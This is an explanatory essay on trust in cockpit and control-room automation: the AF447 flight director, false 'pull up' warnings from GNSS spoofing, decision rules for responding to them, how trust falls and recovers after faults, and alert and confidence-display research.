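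According to the French accident investigation agency's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

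The autopilot would have stayed off until someone pressed a button, but the flight director's bars came back by themselves whenever the computers had usable data. According to the BEA's reconstruction, the bars disappeared and returned four times in about 40 seconds. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but neither pilot called for it.

When the bars returned for the second time, they guided the pilot towards a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate his inputs were already producing. On their fourth return, the target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Four seconds later a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Only lowering the nose could have saved the aircraft, but the bars were guiding him to raise it slightly. This advice was dangerous even though two of the three airspeed measurements were correct again by then.

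The BEA concluded that the flight director had probably influenced the pilot, who was likely trying to follow its bars. It reasoned that the bars had become more believable after disappearing and returning, because a pilot would assume that a display that turns off when its data is bad must be right when it comes back on. The report lists the bars among six possible reasons why the crew did not act on the stall warning.

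AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) notes that the flight recorder did not store what the flight director showed. The investigators had to calculate the bars' position from other data, and for some of the first 30 seconds they could do so only roughly. They could not determine what nose angle the pilot was aiming for. They also could not rule out that the crew had failed to register the stall warning, since another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it. The pilots may also have heard the warning and dismissed it, as most crews in earlier incidents had. The life-support experiments left the same ambiguity, and in this case nobody could ask the people involved.

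The evidence does not fully support AINonline's headline. The BEA attributed the pilot's first sharp pull mainly to surprise and stress, not to the flight director. During the stall warning, he held the nose slightly higher on average than the flight director bars indicated, and the bars were absent for most of the last three minutes. They probably did not cause his mistake, though they may well have encouraged him to persist in it.

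### When limited checking is rational

Some researchers object to calling people complacent just because they don't check everything. If faults are rare and checking takes time from other work, it can be rational to check only a little. Let $p$ be the probability that a piece of advice is wrong, $q$ the chance that a check will reveal this, $L$ the loss from following wrong advice and $C$ the cost of the check. Ignoring the risk that a check leads someone to reject valid advice, checking is worthwhile when

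$$p\,q\,L>C.$$

If one piece of advice in 1,000 is wrong and a 10-second check reveals 90% of errors, the check is worthwhile only if following wrong advice is worse than losing about 11,000 seconds, or three hours, of the operator's time. The check is therefore easily worthwhile when wrong advice would cause a collision, but not when it would cause a reroute that wastes a few minutes.

The first life-support experiment gives the argument some support. Students without an aid misdiagnosed about 9% of the ordinary faults, or roughly 1.7 errors in 19 faults. Students with an aid made almost no errors on the first 18 faults and an average of 0.43 on the last, when the aid was wrong, so they still made fewer errors overall. If they had kept following 43% of the aid's errors, it could have been wrong about one time in five before they would have done better without it.

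For sensor faults, though, an average error rate is a poor guide. If the tool is wrong one time in five near a source of satellite interference, the same 10-second check is worthwhile there even if it prevents a loss of only 56 seconds. The rational policy is to check lightly in normal conditions and thoroughly when there are signs of trouble. But an operator who seldom checks is less likely to notice that the error rate has changed.

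The argument also doesn't justify the choice of the 11 students who opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. They did all the work of checking and gained nothing from it. Perhaps they clicked mainly because the researchers had told them to, and saved their attention for the other tasks. That would be understandable, but it would be a problem for any organisation that requires a cross-check and treats a completed checklist as proof that one took place.

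Designers can make checking easier with a clearer display, but the time limit also matters. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which one version of the life-support aid used management by exception, meaning that it acted unless the operator vetoed the action within a fixed time. People with this version spent longer checking diagnoses than people who had to carry out the actions themselves, perhaps because confirming quickly would not have started the repair any sooner. Practice effects and differences in time pressure make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that management by exception need not discourage checking if the veto period is long enough.

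## Deciding when there is no time to check

Participants in the Delft experiment had 30 seconds to judge each piece of advice. A pilot who hears "pull up" may have less time than that before hitting a mountain, so the standard response is to climb at once and investigate afterwards. This works well when nearly all warnings are true, but false satellite signals now set off warnings in safe flight, and pilots need to know when, if ever, they can stay level.

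The command comes from the terrain warning system (TAWS or EGPWS). Its basic functions use the radio altimeter to detect only the ground directly below. Its look-ahead function locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map and calculates whether the path ahead clears the ground. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, explains that false satellite signals can corrupt the look-ahead function because it relies on the aircraft's position.

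### False warnings and missing warnings

Suppose an airliner is descending through 6,000 feet over the sea at 300 knots, or 5 nautical miles a minute. A false signal causes its software to place it 40 miles inland, heading for an 8,000-foot ridge. The software commands a climb, although there is only water ahead.

If the aircraft is approaching the ridge but the false signal places it over the sea, the look-ahead function gives no warning. The radio altimeter still measures the real ground, but may do so too late. If the slope begins at 4,000 feet and rises 2,000 feet per mile, the aircraft will hit it 12 seconds after passing over its foot.

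A false position can't explain every false warning. In one of CANSO's case studies, from June 2024, an aircraft at about 37,000 feet received a ground warning and climbed. It was already about 8,000 feet above the height of Everest, so the warning would have been false at any location. A false height is the most likely explanation, because the look-ahead function can also use satellite altitude. If a false signal lowers that altitude to sea level, the software may place the aircraft below ground almost anywhere over land.

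| What the false signal does | True situation | What the software calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the position from sea to mountains | Safe | Ground above the flight path | False "pull up" |
| Moves the position from mountains to sea | Dangerous | Only water ahead | No look-ahead warning |
| Lowers the height | Safe | Aircraft close to the ground or below it | False "pull up" |
| Raises the height | Dangerous | Aircraft clears the ridge | No look-ahead warning |
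| Blocks the position | Safe or dangerous | Nothing | No look-ahead warning, perhaps with a failure message |

A missing warning is the more dangerous failure because it leaves the pilot with nothing to accept or reject. The crew can protect themselves only by staying above the minimum safe altitude for the area, using a position that doesn't come from satellites.

As a backup, IATA also recommends air traffic control software that compares an aircraft's reported altitude with the minimum safe altitude and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low. The reported altitude comes from the aircraft's pressure altimeter, so false satellite signals can't change it. But the minimum depends on the aircraft's position, and if the controller's only source of position is ADS-B, false signals will make the software look up the minimum for the wrong place. The check would also have failed on Aeroperú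 603, even with radar, because the aircraft's taped static ports corrupted the altitude it reported.

### Why the effect can outlast the interference

The notes to Clausnitzer's FAA presentation describe a typical flight through an affected area. The aircraft first loses the satellite signal, then picks up a false one. When it leaves the area, the receiver finds the genuine signal again and everything seems normal. But some systems may not have corrected themselves, and the crew now begins to receive warnings.

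The terrain warning system can store false data. In Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, a CNN report from April 2026, Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation calls for changes to prevent this. Receivers can also be slow to recover. In IATA's data on about 370,000 flights, recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases. An airliner at 480 knots covers 240 nautical miles in 30 minutes.

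A map of affected airspace is therefore a poor guide to where false warnings will occur. A crew may pass through interference in cruise, see the cockpit map return to normal, and receive the false warning on approach in another country. Hunt reports that the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, recommends resetting the aircraft's systems on the ground after every flight with suspected interference. This suggests that bad data may persist into the next flight, whose crew might never have been near the interference.

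The delay also makes the warning harder to judge. A pilot at 37,000 feet can tell that there is no mountain ahead, but a pilot in cloud at 3,000 feet cannot tell the same false warning from a true one by its sound.

### The decision rule

A pilot who can't check the warning has to compare two possible mistakes. Let $C$ be the loss from a needless climb, including fuel, delay, injuries to people not strapped in, and the risk of meeting other traffic. Let $L$ be the net loss from ignoring a true warning, which is the loss from the crash minus the loss from the climb that would have prevented it.

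| | Warning is true | Warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | No avoidable loss | $C$ |
| Stay level | $L$ | No avoidable loss |

If $p$ is the probability that the warning is true, climbing has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$ and staying level has an expected cost of $pL$. The pilot should climb when $pL$ is larger, which means when

$$p>\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that ignoring a true warning is 10,000 times as bad as climbing for nothing. Climbing is then the better choice whenever the probability that the warning is true exceeds 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%.

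Suppose that 99 of every 100 warnings are false. The next warning then has a 1% chance of being true, which is still 100 times the threshold, so the pilot should climb. Over 100 warnings, a crew that always climbs will make 99 needless climbs, which add up to 99 units of harm. A crew that never climbs will ignore one true warning, which does 10,000 units of harm, about 100 times as much.

This is hard to accept in practice because experience seems to contradict it. A pilot could get only false warnings for an entire career and correctly conclude that nearly all warnings are false. But that alone would justify ignoring the next one only if false warnings outnumbered true ones by more than 10,000 to 1.

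The ratio of 1 to 10,000 is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on it much. Some crews who ignore a true warning will see the ground in time or clear it by luck. If only one in ten crashed, $L$ would fall to about 1,000 and the threshold would rise to 0.1%, still well below the 1% chance that the warning is true. If 99% of warnings are false, the pilot would be right to stay level only if ignoring a true one were less than 99 times as bad as a needless climb.

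An average rate is a poor guide here too. Suppose 95 of the 100 warnings occur in cruise and are all false, and five occur on approach, where one is true. The overall rate is still 99% false, but a warning on approach has a 20% chance of being true. A pilot who learned to doubt warnings in cruise and doubts them just as much on approach will greatly underestimate that chance.

### What a needless climb can cost

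The strongest argument against always climbing is that another aircraft may be above. EASA revised its safety bulletin on satellite interference in 2024 partly because pilots had reacted to false "pull up" warnings by climbing fast without coordinating with controllers.

CANSO describes three such climbs in one unnamed region next to a conflict zone. In April 2024, in clear weather, a crew on approach abandoned the landing and climbed to 6,500 feet, although the published missed approach procedure stopped at 2,000 feet. The aircraft climbed at 4,700 feet a minute and overshot its selected altitude by 500 feet. At another airport in the region, a crew climbed to 8,000 feet and overshot by 900 feet. Both aircraft landed safely.

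The third was the aircraft at 37,000 feet. Another aircraft was coming the other way at 38,000 feet. The lower aircraft climbed 400 feet before descending again, which reduced the vertical gap from 1,000 feet to 600. The controllers noticed the change in altitude early and told the crew of the climbing aircraft about the other one.

An aircraft climbing at 4,700 feet a minute gains 1,000 feet in 13 seconds, which leaves a controller little time to move other aircraft out of its way. The collision avoidance system may not help, because a "pull up" warning takes priority over traffic alerts. CANSO considers fast, uncoordinated climbs the most serious effect of interference on air traffic control.

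The decision rule can account for this by adding the risk of a collision to $C$. In the table below, the other costs of a needless climb are still 1 unit and ignoring a true warning still costs 10,000. A mid-air collision counts as 20,000 because it involves two aircraft.

| Chance that a needless climb ends in a collision | Threshold for climbing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.012% |
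| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% |

If 99% of warnings are false, staying level would be better only if more than about one needless climb in 200 ended in a collision. The region in CANSO's guide recorded nine uncoordinated climbs in 2024, one of which led to a loss of separation. Nine cases are far too few to estimate the risk of a collision, and aircraft that lose separation are usually still far from colliding. But the true rate is probably much lower than one in 200, because most of the sky above an aircraft is empty at any moment. Other traffic is therefore seldom a good reason to ignore the warning, though it is a good reason to climb no higher than necessary and to tell the controller immediately.

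### Why an independent height changes the answer

The aircraft at 37,000 feet was an exception. Its crew had better evidence than the record of past warnings, because the pressure altimeter doesn't use satellites and showed a height above any ground on Earth. For the warning to be true, the altimeter would have had to be wrong by about 8,000 feet.

Let $e$ be the chance that an independent height would look safe even though the warning was true. Assuming that it always looks safe when the warning is false, the probability that the warning is true falls from $p$ to

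$$p'=\frac{p\,e}{p\,e+(1-p)}.$$

The next table starts with a 1% chance that the warning is true and uses invented values for $e$. The threshold is 0.01% throughout.

| What the crew know | $e$ | Chance that the warning is true | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that 99% of warnings are false | – | 1% | Climb |
| Height is slightly above nearby ground, position doubtful | 1 in 2 | 0.5% | Climb |
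| Height is thousands of feet above all ground in the region | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | Stay level |
| Height is above every mountain on Earth, and separate altimeters agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | Stay level |

The check does not have to be perfect. The crew can stay level when

$$e<\frac{C}{L}\times\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is about 1 in 100 here. If half of all warnings were true, the check would have to be much better, with $e$ below 1 in 10,000. The false-warning rate therefore does matter, but only to a crew that has some other evidence about the warning in front of them.

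The height has to be well above all terrain the aircraft could be near, not just the terrain shown on the map, because the map may be wrong. Above 30,000 feet or so, the crew don't need to know where they are. At 15,000 feet over Europe they need only a rough idea. At 3,000 feet on approach they need an accurate position from a source other than satellites, and by the time they have worked that out it may be too late. Altimeter errors that are trivial in cruise also begin to matter at that height if the aircraft is near a hillside. Setting the altimeter to a pressure that is wrong by 10 hectopascals shifts the reading by about 300 feet.

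A clear view by day is another independent check, and it is quick. If the crew on the first approach in April 2024 could see that the way ahead was clear, they had good evidence that the warning was false. CANSO points out that acting on such evidence conflicts with pilots' training to trust their instruments.

The captain of Aeroperú 603 also trusted his altimeter over the ground warnings, but contradictory speed warnings had already given him reason to doubt it. A crew can trust an altimeter over a look-ahead warning that depends on satellites, but only if they have no reason to doubt the altimeter and the radio altimeter does not contradict it.

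Crews should not have to work all this out during a "pull up" warning. An airline could do most of it before the flight. Suppose the highest ground near the route, with a generous allowance for navigation errors, is 12,000 feet. The airline might choose 16,000 feet as the lowest height at which crews may treat a look-ahead warning as false, provided the altimeters agree. The pilot would then only have to check that the altimeters agree and read at least 16,000 feet. Below that height, the crew would climb unless they could see that the way was clear.

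Helicopter crews would gain little from such a rule. Masson (2026) notes in *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations*, an article for EASA's helicopter community, that helicopters often fly low and close to terrain, and that most have no room for backup inertial systems. Crews can therefore seldom rule out a collision with the ground from their altitude alone, and have to rely much more on what they can see.

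### What the authorities advise

According to a slide in Clausnitzer's 2024 presentation, the pilot must either ignore the warnings or follow the checklists and carry out the mandatory manoeuvre. The pilot cannot mute the warnings or turn them down. The slide doesn't give a rule for choosing between the two options.

EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (bulletin 2022-02R4, revised July 2026) reports false "pull up" warnings in cruise, descent, approach and landing, but does not specify an altitude, phase of flight or other condition in which a crew may disregard a warning or switch off the warning function. EASA tells airlines to follow the manufacturer's instructions for each type of aircraft. The bulletin's recommendations are not mandatory.

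Leaving the details to manufacturers makes some sense, because aircraft differ in where the warning system gets its height data and in what the inhibit switch turns off. But no aircraft can hit a mountain from 37,000 feet, so EASA could state that for all aircraft and leave manufacturers to explain which switch to press. CANSO lists inconsistent responses by flight crews among the problems for controllers, and a common rule would reduce that inconsistency.

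The bulletin does make a needless climb less dangerous. It introduces a standard radio call in which the crew says "GNSS PULL UP", then gives the level they are passing and what they intend to do. Controllers get a matching phrase to warn everyone nearby that a terrain-alert climb is in progress. CANSO's guide, published three months earlier, had listed the lack of standard wording for emergency climbs as a problem. The call reduces $C$ in the decision rule, so climbing is the right choice even when the alert is less likely to be real.

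The FAA published its guide to GNSS interference in December 2025 and version 1.1 in March 2026. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, says the new version was heavily revised. According to Ryan, in *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the guide lists false terrain warnings, time shifts and conflicting position data as signs of interference. It advises crews to cross-check against sources that don't use satellites, prefer approaches that use ground beacons after suspected interference, and report interference to controllers as it happens.

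This is good advice for the minutes before and after a warning, but it doesn't tell a pilot what to do during one. Neither Ryan nor NBAA mentions a condition for disregarding or inhibiting a terrain warning, but they only summarize the guide, which may contain one. In an article whose annex adapts the first version of the guide for helicopter pilots, Masson writes that repeated nuisance alerts do not entitle a crew to disregard integrity warnings, and that crews should treat each one as real until they can prove otherwise. Integrity warnings usually concern the quality of the navigation data rather than terrain, but the same reasoning applies to terrain warnings, since a long run of false alarms does not prove that the next one is false.

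An older industry document is more specific. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advised crews to inhibit the look-ahead function at cruise altitude to prevent false warnings, if they have an approved procedure for doing so. The restriction to cruise altitude fits the decision rule well, because an independent height can rule out a collision with terrain there. OPSGROUP, a network for people who work in flight operations, brought together 950 participants from airlines, air traffic control, manufacturers and aviation authorities in August 2024, according to its *Crew Guidance published by GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). But the advice came from an industry group, and no authority had to adopt it.

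Inhibiting the function is also riskier than disregarding one warning. A pilot who disregards a warning at 37,000 feet will still hear the next one. If the pilot turns the function off, the crew may forget to turn it back on before they descend towards mountains. Even if they remember, the system may still hold false data and give false warnings during the approach. A procedure for inhibiting the function therefore needs a fixed altitude for restoring it and a plan for an approach on which the crew can't rely on it.

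### How common the problem is, and how pilots respond

Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks GPS interference, estimates in Hunt's report that it affects about 900 flights a day. IATA's flight-data programme, which covers more than 300 operators, recorded 57.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, a provisional figure. The rate had roughly doubled from 28.1 in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 before almost levelling off. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, a pace nearly 50% higher.

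None of these figures counts false terrain warnings. Most interference only blocks the signal, and one flight may lose the signal several times. CANSO has more relevant figures for the region next to a conflict zone. Controllers there filed 2,653 reports of interference in 2024, based on what flight crews told them. They classified 799 as spoofing, and 32 reports, about one in 83 of all reports, mentioned a ground proximity warning. CANSO thinks the real number of events is higher because crews don't report everything.

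If each of the nine uncoordinated climbs followed one of those 32 warnings, 28% of the reported warnings led to such a climb. The other 72% of crews did not necessarily ignore the warning. Some may have received only a caution, obtained permission to climb, or been at an altitude that ruled out terrain. The 28% is also unreliable, because a controller will notice a sudden climb but may never hear about a warning that a crew ignored.

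There are better records of pilots climbing needlessly than of pilots no longer responding to warnings. The evidence for the latter is mainly what pilots and officials say. Ron Hay, the president of IFALPA, told Hunt that colleagues regularly receive false warnings and that "It's becoming normalized". He fears that pilots will lose trust in critical safety systems, though he mainly flies Pacific routes and has not experienced interference himself. Finnair's chief flight instructor, Aleksi Kuosmanen, calls it a daily nuisance and says that pilots are used to it. An anonymous airline pilot said that crews sometimes have to use the terrain inhibit switch to silence the alarms.

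The FAA's guide lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots, according to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026). The 2024 workgroup considered the degraded terrain warning system its greatest safety concern. Laboratory research on false alarms makes these concerns plausible. But they are expert opinions about what may happen, and the workgroup's is more than two years old. They don't measure how many pilots respond late or not at all.

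Recorded flight data could provide that measurement. IATA is developing a way to identify spoofing in its programme's data and has proposed analysing terrain warnings linked to interference during departure and arrival. For each warning, the data could show the aircraft's height, how many seconds passed before the crew pulled up, and how far they climbed. Departures and arrivals are the right phases to study because a crew that stays level at 3,000 feet in cloud has probably stopped believing the warning, whereas a crew that does so at 37,000 feet may have judged it correctly.

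## Adjusting trust after a fault

Suppose the controller rejects the advice to turn aircraft A north, and radar then confirms that aircraft B's ADS-B position was 8 miles out. The tool will keep giving advice for the rest of the shift. If the controller ignores all of it, they will miss good advice about the other aircraft. But treating the error as a one-off is also risky, because B is still broadcasting a false position and the next advice that involves it may be just as dangerous.

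The controller needs to learn which sensor failed, under what conditions, and which advice depends on that sensor. The table shows the lesson to draw from each finding.

| What the controller finds | Advice to doubt | When to trust it again |
|---|---|---|
| Only B's ADS-B position disagrees with radar | Any advice that depends on where B is, including advice to other aircraft | When B's position has matched radar for some time |
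| Several aircraft in one area disagree with radar | Advice involving any aircraft that is in the area or has recently crossed it | Aircraft by aircraft, since some receivers recover later than others |
| Every aircraft disagrees with radar by a similar amount | All of it, until someone finds out whether the radar is wrong | When technicians have fixed the cause |
| The data were right but the advice was wrong | All advice of the same kind, however good the data | When the developers have corrected the software |

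Only the third finding justifies doubting everything, and then only for a while.

### How trust falls and recovers

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how much a single piece of advice changes people's trust. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then tried 40 times to pick which of two pictures they had seen. Each time, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's suggestion, chose again, learned whether their final answer was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

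| First choice | Advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When people were right both before and after the advice, a wrong suggestion lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it. This imbalance, which psychologists call a negativity bias, can be reasonable. For example, a tool's advice might be right 98% of the time on sound data and 30% of the time on faulty data, with a 5% chance that B's data are faulty. Wrong advice is then 35 times as likely with faulty data as with sound data (70% against 2%), so one wrong suggestion about B raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 65%. Right advice is only 3.3 times as likely with sound data as with faulty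 data (98% against 30%), so it takes three right suggestions in a row to bring the chance back down to 5%.

The ratio is again three to one by coincidence, but the imbalance exists because an error is more informative than a success when a tool is usually right.

However, the three correct pieces of advice have to be about B. Correct advice about aircraft C, D and E, whose receivers work, is no evidence that B's receiver has recovered. A controller who trusts the whole tool a little more after each correct piece of advice could return to a normal level of trust within minutes in a busy sector, while B's reported position is still wrong.

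Yang and colleagues also found that outcomes affected trust when they shouldn't have. Among people whose first choice was right, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer, but by 3.7 if they kept the right one (p = 0.01), even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. In a control room, most faults do no harm, because someone catches them or no traffic is nearby. A harmless false position is as good a reason to doubt B's receiver as one that nearly causes a collision, but it will probably lower operators' trust less.

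Picking out pictures is a low-stakes task, and these changes might be much larger after a frightening failure. But the general pattern also appears in longer experiments. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40.

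After a fault, people's reported trust and their monitoring may recover at different speeds. *How Can I Trust You?* describes an experiment on cars that drive themselves but may need the driver to take over. After a failure, drivers immediately trusted the automation less and watched the driving more closely, then readjusted both as it worked reliably again. Trust took longer to rebuild than it had taken to fall, but monitoring showed no such difference. A questionnaire could therefore show lingering distrust in people who have already gone back to checking less.

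A long spell of bad advice at the start may damage trust for longer. In an online experiment, 98 people judged whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid whose accuracy changed by 10 percentage points after every 50 images. For one group it rose from 50% to 100%, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Trust declined in both groups. Another 49 people began with an aid that was right 70% of the time, and their trust rose as the aid improved.

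An aid that is right half the time when there are two possible answers is no better than a coin toss, so the first group had good reason to dismiss it. They also received no feedback on their answers or the aid's, which made the improvement hard to notice. But feedback may not be enough. In a follow-up, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people learned immediately how they had done, yet the aid's initial reliability still affected their trust, which did not follow later changes.

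In the first experiment, the group with the improving aid became more accurate as the aid did, even though their trust in it fell. They were probably still using advice they said they distrusted. Operators who report low trust in a tool may therefore still be following it. But if a sensor is faulty during the tool's first weeks in service, managers should not expect a repair to restore trust by itself. They should tell operators what was wrong, which advice it affected and what evidence shows that the repair worked.

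### When distrust spreads to other aids

Distrust can also spread to equipment that never failed. In a simulated flight task by psychologists David Keller and Stephen Rice, people steered while watching several gauges, each with its own automated aid. They treated a perfectly reliable aid much like the unreliable ones beside it, as if all the aids were a single system.

Distrusting one aid because another has failed is a mistake if the two are independent, but not if they share a sensor. The pilots of Aeroperú 603 would have been right to doubt the altimeter when their airspeed readings were faulty, because both instruments depended on static ports that had been taped over. An operator who knows which instruments share a sensor can limit distrust to those instruments.

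People can learn to doubt one kind of output from an aid without doubting another. Students in the life-support experiments learned to doubt an aid when it gave no warning, but not when it gave a diagnosis, although in that case they would have done better to doubt both.

Railway signallers, who use the same automation for years, also seem to trust it selectively. Britain's Automatic Route Setting software (ARS) sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Researchers observed 21 experienced signallers at four signalling centres, recording their activity every five seconds in 90-minute sessions, and gave them a questionnaire about the software. The signallers all agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions, but strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. Their overall trust was neutral, yet only one chose not to use it.

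The other signallers let ARS set most of the routes and spent an average of 9% of their time intervening. Signallers can set a route before the software does, or switch ARS off for one section of track. An air traffic tool could similarly let the controller mark B's position as unreliable, and then withhold any advice that depends on it.

Signallers who intervened least reported more trust in ARS and a better understanding of how it worked and why it made its decisions. Their ratings of its competence did not differ significantly from those of signallers who intervened most. This suggests that understanding matters more than laboratory studies imply, but the evidence is weak. The two groups had only eight and five people. The researchers also tested 19 statements against three kinds of behaviour, and nine of the 57 comparisons were significant, when about three would be expected by chance.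 The study also does not show which came first. Signallers who understand the software may need to intervene less, or those who intervene less may not see the decisions that would puzzle them.

### Compliance and reliance

An alert system can lose an operator's trust by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Researchers therefore distinguish compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance (in this narrower sense, taking no action when there is no alert).

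The two depend on different error rates. In an example with invented figures, a conflict alert system watches 1,000 pairs of aircraft, 50 of which are on course to lose separation.

| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 49 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alerts | 100 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 33% | 89% |
| Chance of a conflict when there is no alert | 1 in 851 | About 1 in 96 |

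With the sensitive setting, controllers have more reason to check an alert before acting on it, but they can be much more confident that there is no conflict when the system gives no alert. With the less sensitive setting, they should take each alert more seriously but keep looking for conflicts themselves.

People tend to adjust their trust to how reliable the automation is. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people more often complied with alarms without checking when more of the alarms were true (regression coefficient 0.74), and more often relied on silence when it was more trustworthy (0.89). They also checked other information more when the automation performed worse. This effect seemed stronger for silences than for alarms, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In Schuler's own experiments,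 people adjusted separately to the rates of false alarms and misses as they learned the result of each decision.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for traffic conflicts. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with the alerts less but tracked better. A system that gives more false alerts usually misses fewer conflicts, so the students may have felt free to spend less time looking for traffic.

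A sensor fault can cause a false alert and a missed alert at the same time. If the data put aircraft B 8 miles behind its true position, the system may raise an alert about an aircraft near the false position and fail to raise one about an aircraft near the true position. The controller will notice the false alert and may learn to comply less with alerts. But the missed alert is more dangerous, and nothing draws attention to it. After one false alert about B, the controller should therefore also stop relying on the absence of alerts about B. The same applies to a pilot who gets a false terrain warning.

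### False alerts in control rooms

Air traffic controllers receive many false or unnecessary alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. In terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports, 44% of conflict alerts were nuisances. These estimates are based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they can't show whether controllers ignored alerts that mattered.

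Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested for a "cry-wolf" effect, in which false alerts make people respond slowly to true ones or not at all. They used radar tracks from 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities to work out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond and whether the aircraft lost separation.

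Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond to them later, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often. Controllers were watching the radar and making their own judgments, and they often acted before the alert came on, so the alert was mostly a backup. In many laboratory tasks, by contrast, the alert is the best evidence people have.

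This result is encouraging, especially because it comes from professionals at work, but it doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. There were only about 260 true alerts. A comparison of five facilities could also easily miss a moderate effect, and it would miss one that was equally strong at all five.

The result is less reassuring for sensor faults. Conflict alerts can be false even when the data are perfect, for example when software projects a continued climb for an aircraft that is about to level off. The controller who told the pilot to level off knows why that alert is false. But if the cause is a wrong aircraft position that also appears on the display, the controller can't tell a false alert from a true one by looking at the screen, or anticipate a true one.

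Frequent false conflict alerts may also make controllers distrust other alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines a system in West African upper airspace that recorded 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. It points out that controllers may start to disregard alarms that use the same sound, such as low-altitude warnings. Giving each alarm its own sound might help limit this distrust.

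### Displays of the system's confidence

A system can display its confidence in each piece of advice instead of leaving operators to work out when the advice is unreliable. The best evidence that this helps comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

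Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Fewer stalls are better evidence than higher trust ratings because they show the pilots made better decisions.

Even an accurate confidence figure can mislead people in individual cases. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students a simulated radar image for one second, then gave them an automated aid's confidence that it contained a target. The ratings of 75%, 50% and 25% matched how often targets were present. With clear images, students adjusted well, reporting a target about 77%, 52% and 34% of the time. But with poor images, they wrongly reported a target in 81% of the empty images rated 75%, compared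 with 57% when they had no aid.

Some of this is unavoidable. People who can't make out an image are right most often if they answer "target" whenever the chance is 75%, although they are then wrong about every empty image. The effect of the aid's reputation is harder to justify. When images were poor and the rating was 50% or 75%, students complied more with an aid described as highly advanced than with one described as obsolete, although the ratings were equally accurate for both.

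Two 2026 studies are less encouraging about giving people information on uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on uncertain words.

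None of these formats significantly improved accuracy, which was 66% without the information and 62–65% with it. Highlighting words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. People who saw scores for each step clicked links to check the answer on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for an independent check, which an operator with a faulty sensor still needs to make.

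In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score and a separate score for how reliable the prediction was. Warning people about the AI's limitations had some effect on their ratings of individual cases, but not on their overall trust in the system. Their trust also did not become better calibrated with experience, which is not surprising because they did not learn which assessments were correct.

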